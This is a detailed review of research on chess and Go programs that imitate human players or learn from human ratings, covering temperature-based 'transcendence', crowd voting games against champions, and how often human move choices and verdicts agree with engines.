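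Carlson varied the ratings from 2400 to 3200 in three fixed positions. In the middlegame position, the probability of the most likely move fell from 0.65 to 0.27 at the highest setting, and Carlson thought the training data didn't justify so large a change. Three positions are too few to show whether the higher setting wins more games or fewer, but the results give no reason to think the network has learned from ordinary players how a much better player would play.

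### Why better prediction need not mean better play

A closer copy of a very strong player usually plays better. When Monroe and colleagues trained small networks on Leela's moves, a design change that raised accuracy in predicting those moves from 56.6% to 58.5% also added 83 Elo points. But a program that matched every move of a player rated 1500 would play at 1500. A program that matched fewer of that player's moves could be stronger if it differed mainly where the player makes mistakes.

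An engine's playing strength is only loosely connected to how often it chooses the same move as a human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited Stockfish to various search depths and counted how often it matched the human's move. At depth 5, its best result for any group of players was 35.4%, lower than at depth 1. At depths 11, 13 and 15, it matched human moves almost equally often, although its playing strength differed considerably.

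Even among programs that copy the same players, one that predicts their moves more accurately can play worse. Silver and colleagues trained several versions of AlphaGo's imitation network and had each play a reference version, without search. The versions differed in size and in how much information about the board they received. Some also averaged their predictions over the board's eight rotations and reflections.

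| Network | Accuracy | Games won against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version, full information | 55.4% | 50% |
| Same size, least information, averaged | 55.7% | 32% |
| Same size, more information, averaged | 55.8% | 42% |
| Larger, full information | 55.9% | 67% |
| Larger, full information, averaged | 57.0% | 69% |

The larger network was half a percentage point more accurate than the reference but won two-thirds of the games. Averaging improved its accuracy by another 1.1 points but hardly changed its results in games. The version with the least information was more accurate than the reference but lost about two-thirds of its games.

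That version's input showed where the stones were and how recently each had been played. It did not directly include other information, such as how many stones a move would capture or whether a long chase across the board would succeed. Such facts probably settle the choice in only a small share of positions, so leaving them out reduces accuracy only slightly. But a wrong move in one of those positions may lose a large group of stones, and the game with it.

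The same arithmetic applies to chess. In a game of 40 moves, one blunder changes a program's accuracy in matching human moves by at most 2.5 percentage points, no more than a harmless choice between two equally good moves. A program also loses accuracy when it avoids a blunder that the human made. Averages over hundreds of thousands of positions can therefore hide the few moves that decide games. Testing a program on positions from human games also can't show how its own mistakes compound.

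### Where copying runs out

If strong players find some of their moves by calculation, an engine's analysis should help to predict those moves. Carlson tested this with a program called Matilda. It takes the sixteen moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities, uses Stockfish to search and evaluate each, and passes the results to a small additional network. This network adjusts the sixteen probabilities, while Maia-3 stays unchanged.

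The next table shows how much Matilda reduced the average penalty on moves it had not trained on. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Carlson compared two smaller-scale versions trained on the same data, one with the engine's evaluations and one without.

| Player's rating | Matilda's improvement on Maia-3 | Improvement due to engine evaluations in the paired test |
|---|---|---|
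| 2500–2800 | about 0.5% | not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| above 3000 | 21.9% | 9.6% |

For players above 3000, the average penalty fell from 1.165 to 0.910, which means the typical probability given to the move actually played rose from about 31% to 40%. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.2%. Slightly more than a quarter of these positions came from slower games, which Maia-3 had never trained on, but the penalty still fell by 18.5% in fast games alone.

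These gains are in predicting human moves, not in playing strength. Matilda learns to predict whether strong players will find the engine's move, so a perfect version would miss it as often as they do. Carlson has released Matilda as a playable engine but gives no rating for it. Anyone who wanted only strong moves could ignore Maia-3 and play Stockfish's first choice.

The small gain below 2800 is weak evidence of how much those players calculate. Carlson ran Stockfish only on this group's positions from slower games, which were a small part of the total, so Matilda had no engine evaluations for most of them. For players rated 2700 to 2800, the improvement was 6.8% where evaluations were available. Some of that may come from adjusting to slower games, so the rating at which calculation begins to matter remains uncertain.

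The paired test is better evidence. The version without engine evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5% above 2800, even though it had trained on millions of extra moves by strong players. More examples of their play alone helped little. A larger network might learn more from such examples, but few are available. After Carlson removed bots and suspected cheats, only 154 accounts rated above 3000 remained from two years of games.

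Stockfish's evaluations helped most in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a mistake and the human played the best candidate move instead. In the 886 such positions, out of roughly 49,000 tested, Stockfish rated Maia-3's move at least one pawn worse than the best candidate, and the evaluations reduced the penalty by 41%. In positions where the human didn't play Stockfish's top-rated move, the evaluations made the predictions about 4% worse.

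Maia-3 rarely misses the right move altogether. Even for players above 3000, the move played was among the sixteen it rated most likely in 99.7% of positions. It can list the plausible moves but often can't identify which one works. Carlson compares this with the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's account of how masters examine only a few candidate moves deeply. De Groot also found that masters calculate little more than weaker players do, and later research attributed their advantage mainly to recognising patterns. Matilda's results fit a combination of the two, with pattern recognition used to find candidate moves and calculation used to choose between them.

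Cheating could also explain the results above 3000, since players who secretly consult an engine would choose the engine's moves. Carlson can exclude only the accounts that Lichess has flagged, so some cheats may well remain. Before the exclusions, bots and flagged accounts made up between 76% and 98% of the data at this level. Honest players can also memorise engine moves, although the improvement came mostly after the opening, where memory helps less.

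Carlson's experiments with Go help rule this out. The program combined KataGo's human-imitation network with a KataGo search. Adding the search results improved predictions of professionals' moves by 2.2% for games from 2025 and by 1.8% for games from 2014 and 2015. The earlier players had no engine stronger than themselves to cheat with or learn from, so they must have found those moves on their own. For amateurs the improvement was close to zero, but Carlson used a different search procedure for their games, which makes the contrast with professionals less reliable.

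Ratings would not automatically solve the copier's problem. A rater who studies a position for an hour can discover that a natural move loses, but the agent's network has to predict her rating from the position alone. AlphaGo Zero, which trained itself to play Go, shows that a network can learn to do this from enough examples of careful play. In its first three days of training, it played 4.9 million games against itself, searching before every move. At about 150 moves a game, that is about 700 million positions. A person who studied one position an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 350,000 years to study them all.

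## When does pooling many people's choices beat the individuals?

Pooling people's choices helps when they make different mistakes. If people are more likely to pick a good move than any particular bad one, the good move will nearly always win the vote in a large crowd, even if most of the crowd chooses something else. But when many people make the same mistake, a vote picks that mistake more reliably than any one of them would. Both effects could influence an approval-based agent, because its developers would probably collect ratings from many people rather than one.

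### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose 40% of voters find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six worse moves, so that each of those gets about 10%. Or suppose the 60% all choose the same worse move. A single voter picked at random is right 40% of the time in both cases, but a large group picks the best move far more often in the first case than in the second. The table gives the chance that the best move wins, with ties settled at random.

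| Voters | Mistakes scattered over six moves | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 25 | 95% | 15% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2% |

With thousands of voters, the crowd is practically always right in the first case and always wrong in the second.

The best move can win with less than a majority if it gets more votes than any other move, but it takes many voters to reliably detect a small lead. If 31% of people favour the best move and 29% favour its nearest rival, the best move will finish ahead of that rival only about 84% of the time in a vote of 1,500 people. All these figures assume that people decide independently; if they copy each other, a thousand votes may contain no more information than a handful.

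Averaging people's ratings can pick the best move when a majority vote would not. Suppose 60% of raters overlook the refutation of a natural move, and give it 0.7 and the best move 0.6. The other 40% see the refutation and give the natural move 0.1 and the best move 0.7. The natural move would win a vote by 60 to 40, but its average rating is only 0.46, against 0.64 for the best move, so an agent that learned the average ratings would play the best move. The average favors the best move because the raters who are right have a stronger preference than the raters who are wrong. Averaging could also reject a sound sacrifice that most raters prefer, if a minority wrongly fear it and rate it very low.

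### Chess programs that outplayed their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in programs that imitate people. They call it "transcendence" when a program learns from several people's choices and then does better than the best of them.

ChessFormer, the program Zhang and colleagues built, is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It has 50 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers started from about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three versions, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

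Each version learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the players' ratings or the rules. If it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

To measure ChessFormer's strength, Zhang and colleagues had each version play 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish. They had estimated the Lichess ratings of those levels at roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play the Maia bots. When ChessFormer nearly always played its most probable move, the versions trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

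Elsewhere in the paper, the first version's rating is nearer 1450. Even at that rating, it was about 450 points above the best players it had learned from, so by the Elo formula it should score about 93% against them. This estimate is rough because the rating comes from games against an engine.

 

The program also has no clock, whereas some of the players' blunders probably came from having only seconds left.

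### Why the most probable move matters

A setting called temperature controls how the program turns its probabilities into moves. If p is the probability of a move and τ the temperature, the program in effect plays that move with a probability proportional to

p^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Lower temperatures favour the most likely move. If the best move has a probability of 40% and six others have 10% each, the program plays the best move 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.25. Zhang and colleagues used temperatures as low as 0.001, where the program almost always plays the move that would win a vote among the players it learned from.

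Their Proposition 1 proves that the program can't surpass its best source at a temperature of 1. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data in every position, and player i chooses moves according to the policy f_i. A perfectly trained program learns the average of their policies. If R is the average quality of the moves a policy chooses over some fixed set of positions, then

R(program) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k ≤ the largest R(f_i).

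For instance, three players who find the best move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time produce a program that finds it 50% of the time.

The proof covers only single decisions. Over a whole game, mixing players' moves can do better than each player alone. If one player always gets the opening right and the endgame wrong, and another does the opposite, each loses every game. A program that picks one of them at random to follow in the opening, and picks again for the endgame, gets both right a quarter of the time. It is hard to say how often mixing helps in real chess.

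By Proposition 2, sampling moves at some low temperature beats every source player exactly when always playing the most probable move does. This can happen even with a single source player, if that player usually finds the best move and errs only at random.

The gain can be much larger with specialists. Suppose ten players each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions and choose at random among 30 legal moves everywhere else. Each player finds the best move about 13% of the time. When their choices are averaged in any given position, the nine players who don't know it give every move a probability of 3%, and the one who does raises the best move to 13%. Sampling from these probabilities is no better than asking a single player, but always choosing the most probable move gives the best move every time.

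After about move 15, most positions in the data occur only once, so the data contain only one player's choice for each. The network therefore has to estimate from similar positions what a crowd would have played. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and the experiment.

### Where the extra strength came from

To find out which moves improved, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games in which the version trained on players rated up to 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest level of Stockfish. For each move in those games, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish evaluate them.

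| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning after the move | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Move was Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Move was among Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain exceeded five points in some positions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that large gains in relatively few positions account for most of the extra strength. This fits the results from AlphaGo's imitation networks, where slightly more accurate networks won many more games.

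In one example, Black's queen can capture a rook or a bishop, but White would then take the queen. The program sometimes makes one of these captures at higher temperatures, but at low temperatures it safely takes a pawn with check. Although many players rated 1000 would lose their queen here, they split between the two bad captures, and enough of the others find the safe move to make it the most common choice.

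A gain of 2.15 points per move does not imply an 82-point gain in the program's score over an average game of 38 moves. The performance difference lemma requires forecasts of how this program would go on to play, and Stockfish's estimates are not such forecasts. At the low temperature, the program still missed Stockfish's first choice seven times out of ten.

Zhang and colleagues write that the low temperature averages out errors and gives no evidence that a program can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. On this account, the best a pooled program can do is play the crowd's favourite move every time. That may be far better than any member of the crowd plays, but it will never include a move that hardly anyone considers.

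They also tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures raised the scores. That supports the idea that low temperatures remove noise, but the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

### Why stronger players gained less

The version trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because the players were too alike. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes. But players rated 1500 differ from those rated 2000 in more than random mistakes. They also lack knowledge that the stronger players have, and because their peers lack it too, pooling their choices doesn't supply it.

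They tested this by measuring how much people's moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games from each training set. There were roughly 3,000 such positions per set. People's choices varied less in the sets with higher rating limits. A small simulation gave a consistent result. A program that learned from five artificial experts beat the best of them when the experts' errors differed widely and the temperature was low.

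The measurement in chess is rather indirect, because positions that recur so often come mostly from openings and endgames, while games are often decided in between. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more shared mistakes, since strong players agree on good moves too. Another possible explanation is that a small network playing without a board can't get much beyond a rating of 1500, whatever games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

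The Maia bots also outplay the players in the rating bands they were trained on, and for them too, pooling can cancel random mistakes but not shared ones. Anderson and colleagues describe a tempting but wrong pawn move, b6, that Maia predicts people will stop playing only at a rating of around 1500. If most players rated 1100 choose b6, training on more of their games won't correct the mistake.

### When contributors know different things

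In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked how a program could outperform its sources other than by cancelling out their errors. They invented connected facts about fictional people and places, so that no language model could already have been trained on them, and simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about them.

In the simplest experiment, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's. The experts' false answers almost never coincided, so conditions were nearly ideal for a vote.

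Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, and then a vote can fail. A program can still do well if people mostly speak about what they know. For two experts a and b, the condition they derive is that

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well each expert answers a given question and g is the share of the data on that question that comes from each. In other words, the better-informed expert has to supply more of the answers. In their simulations, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 10% or 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept largely to their own subjects.

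Chess players probably supply somewhat more of the moves in positions they play well, because they steer for openings they know. Suppose one player finds the right move 90% of the time in the Two Knights Defence and 50% of the time in the French Defence, and another does the reverse. Averaged over both openings, each is right 70% of the time. If the specialist supplies 80% of the recorded moves in each opening, a program that only reproduces the recorded mix of moves is right 82% of the time. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally in every position.

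This advantage would disappear if a developer asked every rater to judge the same random sample of positions. Letting people rate the openings they play, or weighting their ratings by how well they know a position, might preserve it.

Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine two facts when no single expert knew both. One expert might know where a person was born, and another who governs that place. Models answered 34% of such two-step questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When they wrote out the intermediate step, they answered over 60% correctly. A chess program might similarly join the start of one player's plan to the finish of another's. But all the facts needed were in the training data, and Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills.

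### Crowds against champions

Several famous players have taken on a crowd that voted on every move. Five of the games were especially large.

| Opponent | Participants | Length | Crowd's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov, 1999 | about 50,000 | 62 moves in four months | lost |
| Viswanathan Anand, 2024 | 68,969 | 24 moves in 29 days | lost |
| Hans Niemann, 2024 | 106,638 | 71 moves in 42 minutes | lost |
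| Magnus Carlsen, 2025 | over 143,000 | 32 moves in six weeks | drew |
| Levy Rozman, 2025 | 225,054 | 41 moves in two months | lost |

The participant numbers include everyone who joined, but far fewer people voted on a typical move. In most of these games, the crowd had a day or so to think, a discussion forum and expert coaches. These games are therefore a poorer test of voting than ChessFormer, whose sources chose their moves alone.

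The game against Kasparov, then world champion, made crowds look formidable. Every other day, Kasparov's move appeared with recommendations from four young coaches. People then had 18 hours to vote on Black's reply, and about 5,000 did so on a typical move (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). Nielsen recounts in *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and later said he had put more energy into this game than into any other. An earlier crowd, which coordinated much less, had lost heavily to Anatoly Karpov.

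Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, one of the coaches, who was 15. She collected the best ideas from the forum and from several grandmasters, and arranged them in a public tree of moves and replies. Her recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50. She also found the crowd's most admired move, a new queen move on move 10. Before the vote, she checked it with her trainers and wrote to another coach that she would propose it.

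The votes were therefore far from independent. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimated in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' moves, and counted 10 to 20 regular analysts on the forum. A voter rated a little over 1800 commented on Nielsen's essay that by move 18 he rarely looked at anyone's suggestions except Krush's.

Informed votes gathered behind one or two recommendations, while careless ones scattered. On one turn 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, and obviously bad moves sometimes got as much as 10%, without doing any harm. Another voter, baffled that the crowd had held out so long, asked how it could play better than weaker grandmasters if it was in effect choosing at random among their moves. His reasoning resembles Proposition 1, but it doesn't apply here because the crowd's choices weren't random.

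The crowd lost the game by following one adviser. Computers have since worked out the correct result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, and their tables show that the game was still a draw when it reached seven pieces after move 50. The crowd's 52nd move also kept the draw, although Marko and Haworth, writing soon after the game, blamed it for weakening the crowd's position. The losing mistake was a pawn advance on move 54, which Krush had recommended. Each of the other three coaches had proposed a queen move that would have drawn.

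The long thinking time also helped the crowd. One of Nielsen's readers, a strong tournament player, reported that opponents rated 1,000 points below him were much harder to beat when they had about a day for each move. Both sides also used computers, and Kasparov read the crowd's forum. Some votes may not have been genuine. Marko and Haworth describe a demonstration in which one man supplied 5% of the vote for a move.

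Later crowds did less well with similar help. Anand beat a crowd with four coaches in 24 moves, a win Green describes as convincing in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*. Luke McShane, in the Spectator, traces the defeat to move 14, when the crowd took a pawn with its queen. The capture looked natural because it also defended a pawn and attacked another, but it allowed a crushing attack on the king. McShane names two stronger moves and doubts that crowds reliably choose good ones.

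Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that Carlsen's opponents had 24 hours for each vote. They played a variant with shuffled starting pieces, which makes memorised openings much less useful. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move. On move five, 35% of the crowd voted for a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and the move that was chosen got only 700 more votes. Carlsen thought the crowd played soundly after that and gave him no real chances.

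One draw against Carlsen is weak evidence of great strength. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below him should score about 9% against him. If that score came entirely from draws, that player would draw nearly one game in five.

The largest crowd lost to the lowest-titled opponent, Rozman (known online as GothamChess). He is an International Master, the title below grandmaster. According to TarjeiJS, in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, the coaches couldn't curb the voters' enthusiasm for captures. The crowd narrowly avoided a bad pawn advance on move 16, then voted for it on move 17. On the next turn the coaches rallied people behind a good move, which won by 17 votes, but three moves later the crowd fell into a trap. With 988,000 votes over the whole game, random errors should have cancelled out, so the mistakes the crowd played were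 mostly ones that many voters shared.

These results fit poorly with a guess in *World Champ Draws Match vs World*, a Chess.com report, that voting crowds play above 2650, the level of a strong grandmaster. The report covered an earlier game in which more than 5,000 voters drew with Anand while he was playing other opponents. A player rated 2650 should score about 80% against one rated 2400, a typical rating for an International Master.

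Any voter at home could also have consulted an engine, and the published results don't show which voters did. Engine use would normally make a crowd stronger, so it casts more doubt on the draw with Carlsen than on the defeats.

In the game against Niemann, an American grandmaster, voters had 30 seconds to choose among three suggestions from a system based on the Stockfish engine: one at grandmaster level, one advanced and one amateur, according to World Chess' *Epic 'Hans Niemann vs. You' Match Wins W3 Award for Excellence* (2025). Niemann won, even though he seems to have had about five minutes for the entire game. The 71 votes, at 30 seconds each, would take up some 35 of its 42 minutes.

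According to the organiser's earlier statement, World Chess' *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024* (2024), almost half of the choices were grandmaster-level. If this figure counts individual votes, and people had split in much the same way on every turn, the grandmaster suggestion would have won nearly every vote. The crowd's loss to Niemann then suggests either that voters concentrated on weaker suggestions in some positions or that the grandmaster suggestions weren't strong enough to beat him. If the figure counts the moves played, the crowd rejected the best available suggestion more than half the time.

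## How often do people's verdicts on moves agree with engines?

Top grandmasters play the engine's first choice in a little over half of positions, and ordinary club players in a little over 40%. How often people's verdicts on moves agree with an engine is much less certain, because hardly anyone has asked people to rate a representative set of moves and then compared the ratings with an engine's. The closest evidence comes from published annotations, where a chess program's evaluation agreed with annotators' preferences between moves about two-thirds of the time.

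The two measurements need to be kept apart, because an approval-based agent learns from people's verdicts and not from the moves they play.

### How often players choose the engine's move

*Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* compared fourteen world champions by the moves they chose in title matches. Guid and Bratko used the chess program Crafty to search more than 37,000 positions to a depth of 12 half-moves, and measured how much worse it rated the champion's move than its own best move. The average loss ranged from 0.10 pawns per move for José Raúl Capablanca to 0.23 for Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion. Errors of more than a pawn made up about 1% of Capablanca's moves and 5% of Steinitz's.

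The researchers skipped the first 11 moves of each game, partly because later champions knew far more opening theory. They also dropped moves where one side was more than two pawns ahead whichever move the champion chose. A player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one, and a player who is losing may set a trap that would fail against an engine.

Most strong players find the right move when only one avoids disaster, so a champion who faces many such positions will match the engine more often without playing any better. Vladimir Kramnik, Bobby Fischer and Alexander Alekhine had the highest raw shares of best moves, but their positions also had large gaps between the best move and the second-best. Capablanca's positions had the smallest gaps. When Guid and Bratko recalculated the shares as if everyone had faced the same mix of gaps, Capablanca came first with 57% and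 Steinitz came last with 46%.

Crafty was probably weaker than some of the champions it was used to assess. Guid and Bratko's follow-up, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, repeated the analysis with stronger programs and at different depths. Players who differed clearly stayed in the same order, but the size of the losses changed considerably from program to program. In one position from a 1914 game, ten programs searching to the same depth gave evaluations from −0.35 to +0.20. Even Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, lost 0.08 pawns per move as measured by Crafty. Some of Capablanca's measured loss of 0.10 is therefore probably due to Crafty's errors.

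Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, extended the comparison to ordinary tournament players. They used games between opponents with nearly equal ratings and had the program Rybka 3 evaluate almost every reasonable move to a depth of 13. They left out the first eight moves, repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The table gives some of their results for 2006 to 2009.

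| Players' Elo rating | Played the engine's first choice | Average error per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 0.092 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1800 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The errors are measured in pawns, on a scale that gives errors less weight when one side is already ahead. Falling from equality to a pawn down counts as 0.69, and falling from two pawns up to one pawn up counts as 0.41.

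Agreement with engines rises by only 13 percentage points between Elo ratings of 1600 and 2700, although by the Elo formula the weaker player would score about one point in 560 games against the stronger. Average error separates the two levels better, since it is more than twice as large at 1600 as at 2700.

Regan and Haworth accounted for forced moves with a statistical model that predicts how often a player of a given skill will choose each move, based on how much worse it is than the best move. If five moves are almost equally good, players should choose each roughly 20% of the time, but they should choose a move far more often if it is much better than the others. The model can then estimate how often a player of fixed strength would match the engine in any set of positions, which shows how forcing those positions are.

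At this depth Rybka played at an estimated rating of 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest players in the sample, so those players may well have been right when they disagreed with it. Newer studies use far stronger engines. *Computers and chess masters* uses Stockfish 16 at depth 15, and *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* uses Stockfish 17 at depth 22.

Agreement is lower in the faster games on Lichess. In the Maia study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that Stockfish at depth 15 matched the moves of players rated 1900 about 41% of the time and those of players rated 1100 about 36% of the time. They excluded each side's first five moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Regan and Haworth's because the engines, rating scales and time limits differ.

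Agreement of 100% is not a sensible target, because engines also disagree with each other. In the same study, each pair of Stockfish or Leela versions agreed in fewer than 79% of positions. Many positions have several good moves, and tiny differences in an engine's evaluations can determine which one it lists first.

### Why the agreement rate misleads

Suppose one player matches the engine on 38 of 40 moves, or 95%, but each of his two errors lowers his winning chances by 0.30, for a total loss of 0.60. Another player matches it on only 24 of 40 moves, or 60%, but each of her other 16 moves lowers her chances by 0.005, for a total loss of 0.08. She disagrees with the engine eight times as often as he does but loses less than a seventh as much.

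Two serious errors in 40 moves is not unusual. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used four engines to analyse 726,120 positions from tournament games and reported large mistakes on about 4% of moves. According to ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, the researcher Alliot modelled 26,000 games by world champions based on how often and how badly each player erred. He reported that the model predicted match results better than Elo ratings did.

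The average error is harder to interpret in one-sided games. Regan and colleagues found that people make larger errors, in pawns, the further the game is from equality. Players may sensibly care less about a pawn when the game is nearly decided, or they may perceive a difference in proportion to the total advantage. Players facing a much stronger or weaker opponent have reason to take risks at different points, yet their errors were still smallest when the position was level. This is some evidence against the idea that they were calculating risks.

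Agreement can mislead even more when people rate moves instead of choosing them, because most moves that people play are sound. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell good moves from bad ones when commenting on chess. It counted a move as good if it lowered the player's winning chances by at most 10 percentage points and as bad if it lowered them by more than 20. Of the 265 moves scored, 224 were good, so a commentator who called every move good would have agreed with the engine 84.5% of the time.

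Without access to an engine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves. The published scores imply that only five of them were among the 41 bad moves. Its verdicts still matched the engine's on about 74% of all the moves.

A high rate of agreement on pairs of moves can also overstate how well an approval-based agent would play, because the agent plays only the highest-rated move. Suppose a position has one good move and 29 bad ones, and a rater correctly prefers the good move to any given bad one 98% of the time. If her errors were independent, she would rate at least one bad move above the good one in 44% of positions. The real share is probably lower, since a rater who misunderstands the good move will underrate it in every comparison, which concentrates the errors in fewer positions.

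### What annotators prefer and admire

Published annotations are the largest collection of human verdicts on moves. Annotators may consult colleagues, books or computers, and they often mark unplayed alternatives as well as the moves played. An annotator who marks one move ?! and another in the same position ?? evidently prefers the first.

Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, collected such preferences from 86,767 annotated games in a commercial database. Removing ambiguous pairs and pairs with equal marks left 190,143 preferences. They collected the data to train a program, but as a baseline they also tested how often the evaluation function of an existing engine, Cuckoo, scored the annotator's preferred move higher. It did so for 66.2% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

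This is only a rough check on the annotators. Cuckoo was a strong program but much weaker than today's engines, and it evaluated the position at the end of a short search instead of analysing each move at length. Some of the disagreements must be its mistakes. Annotators also choose which moves to mark, so the sample leaves out most of the dull or absurd moves that an approval-based agent would need ratings for. A modern engine could recheck all 190,143 preferences, but nobody appears to have published such a check.

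Wirth and Fürnkranz found direct contradictions between annotators in fewer than 0.2% of preferences. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two annotators can contradict each other only if both have marked the same two moves in the same position, and most positions after the opening occur in a single game. Annotators may also have read each other's work or used the same engine.

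When people judge the same material separately, they agree less. Hebbar and colleagues asked four players, with fast-game Lichess ratings between 1800 and 2200, to check 50 claims from computer-written chess commentary while able to see an engine's analysis. Each pair of players agreed on 73% to 91% of the claims. Agreement beyond chance was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although this statistic tends to be low when most items have the same correct answer, as they did here. The claims concerned things like threats and plans, so the figures don't transfer directly to ratings of moves.

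Hebbar and colleagues excluded moves that lose between 10 and 20 percentage points because, they observe, human annotators routinely disagree with engines when rating them, often for good practical reasons. They give no figure for how often annotators disagree.

People disagree with engines partly because an engine's evaluation assumes excellent play afterwards. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that positions an engine rates as equal can produce lopsided results in games between people. If a rater marks down a sound sacrifice because she couldn't follow it up, she disagrees with the engine, but her rating may still accurately forecast her own results, as Theorem C.4 requires.

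Whether engines rank a move first only partly predicts whether people will mark it as brilliant (!!). Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, compared 820 moves that Lichess users had marked !! with moves that had other marks, leaving out the bad ones. They trained programs to tell the two groups apart, where guessing would be right half the time. A program given only whether two engines ranked the move first, at several depths of search, was right 64% of the time. With thousands of details about the possible continuations, accuracy rose to 79%.

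The difference came partly from how hard the moves were to find. Brilliant moves tended to look poor after a very short search and better after a longer one. Zaidi and Guerzhoy also changed the data so that Maia, the weaker of their two engines, appeared to rate a move as terrible. This made their program slightly more likely to call the move brilliant, by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the value they inserted also stood for missing data, so the low rating may not fully explain the increase.

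Most of the moves in the comparison were reasonable, so the low accuracy of 64% means that strength alone isn't enough for a move to get !!, not that people admire bad moves. An agent that treated !! as the highest rating would tend to prefer a surprising move to a plain one of equal strength, and perhaps even to a slightly better plain one. Raters would need clear instructions to judge winning chances and ignore beauty.

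### How accurately players judge positions

Rating a move largely means evaluating the position it leads to, a skill psychologists have tested directly. In *Intuition in chess*, 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, saw positions briefly and judged who was better, on a scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers compared each answer with a computer's evaluation.

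Differences in skill accounted for 44% of the variation in players' errors. Everyone in the study was a strong player, so skill might account for more of the variation in a group that included beginners. Players were also less accurate in complicated positions and in positions where one side had a large advantage. The effect of large advantages may partly reflect caution, since a player who answered "equal" every time would be exactly right about level positions and furthest off when one side was clearly winning.

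A player can misjudge positions and still rank moves correctly. If he always overrates White by the same amount, the error cancels when he compares White's moves. An error that affects only one of the moves doesn't cancel, such as overlooking a threat that arises only after that move. The study measured how far off players' evaluations were, not whether they could rank the moves correctly, and it gave them little time.

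### Is judging easier than finding?

People can recognise some good moves that they would not have found themselves, such as a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in three moves, because they have few lines of play to check. If the opponent never has more than two legal replies, a player who has seen the idea needs to check at most four lines. If the attacking moves were quiet and left 30 replies each time, there would be 900. Showing a player a quiet move like this saves them from having to find it but hardly reduces the work of judging it.

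Raters also have to compare moves. A player shown one strong move may rightly approve of it, but the agent will play it only if she rates it above every alternative. At a minute per move, rating every option in a position with 30 legal moves would take her half an hour.

In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether people recognise strong moves. They recruited players online, screened them for basic competence and gave them puzzles from a pool of 24. Each puzzle listed Stockfish's best move and four plausible alternatives, chosen partly because people often play them. Players answered alone, discussed the puzzle in a small group by text chat, then answered alone again.

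One of the study's scores is 1 for choosing the best of the five moves, 1/2 for the second-best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Working alone, the players averaged 0.473. Somebody choosing at random would average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 0.457.

The players did barely better than chance, even though the best move was among the options. If their wrong answers were spread evenly across the other four moves, only about 22% of players chose the best one.

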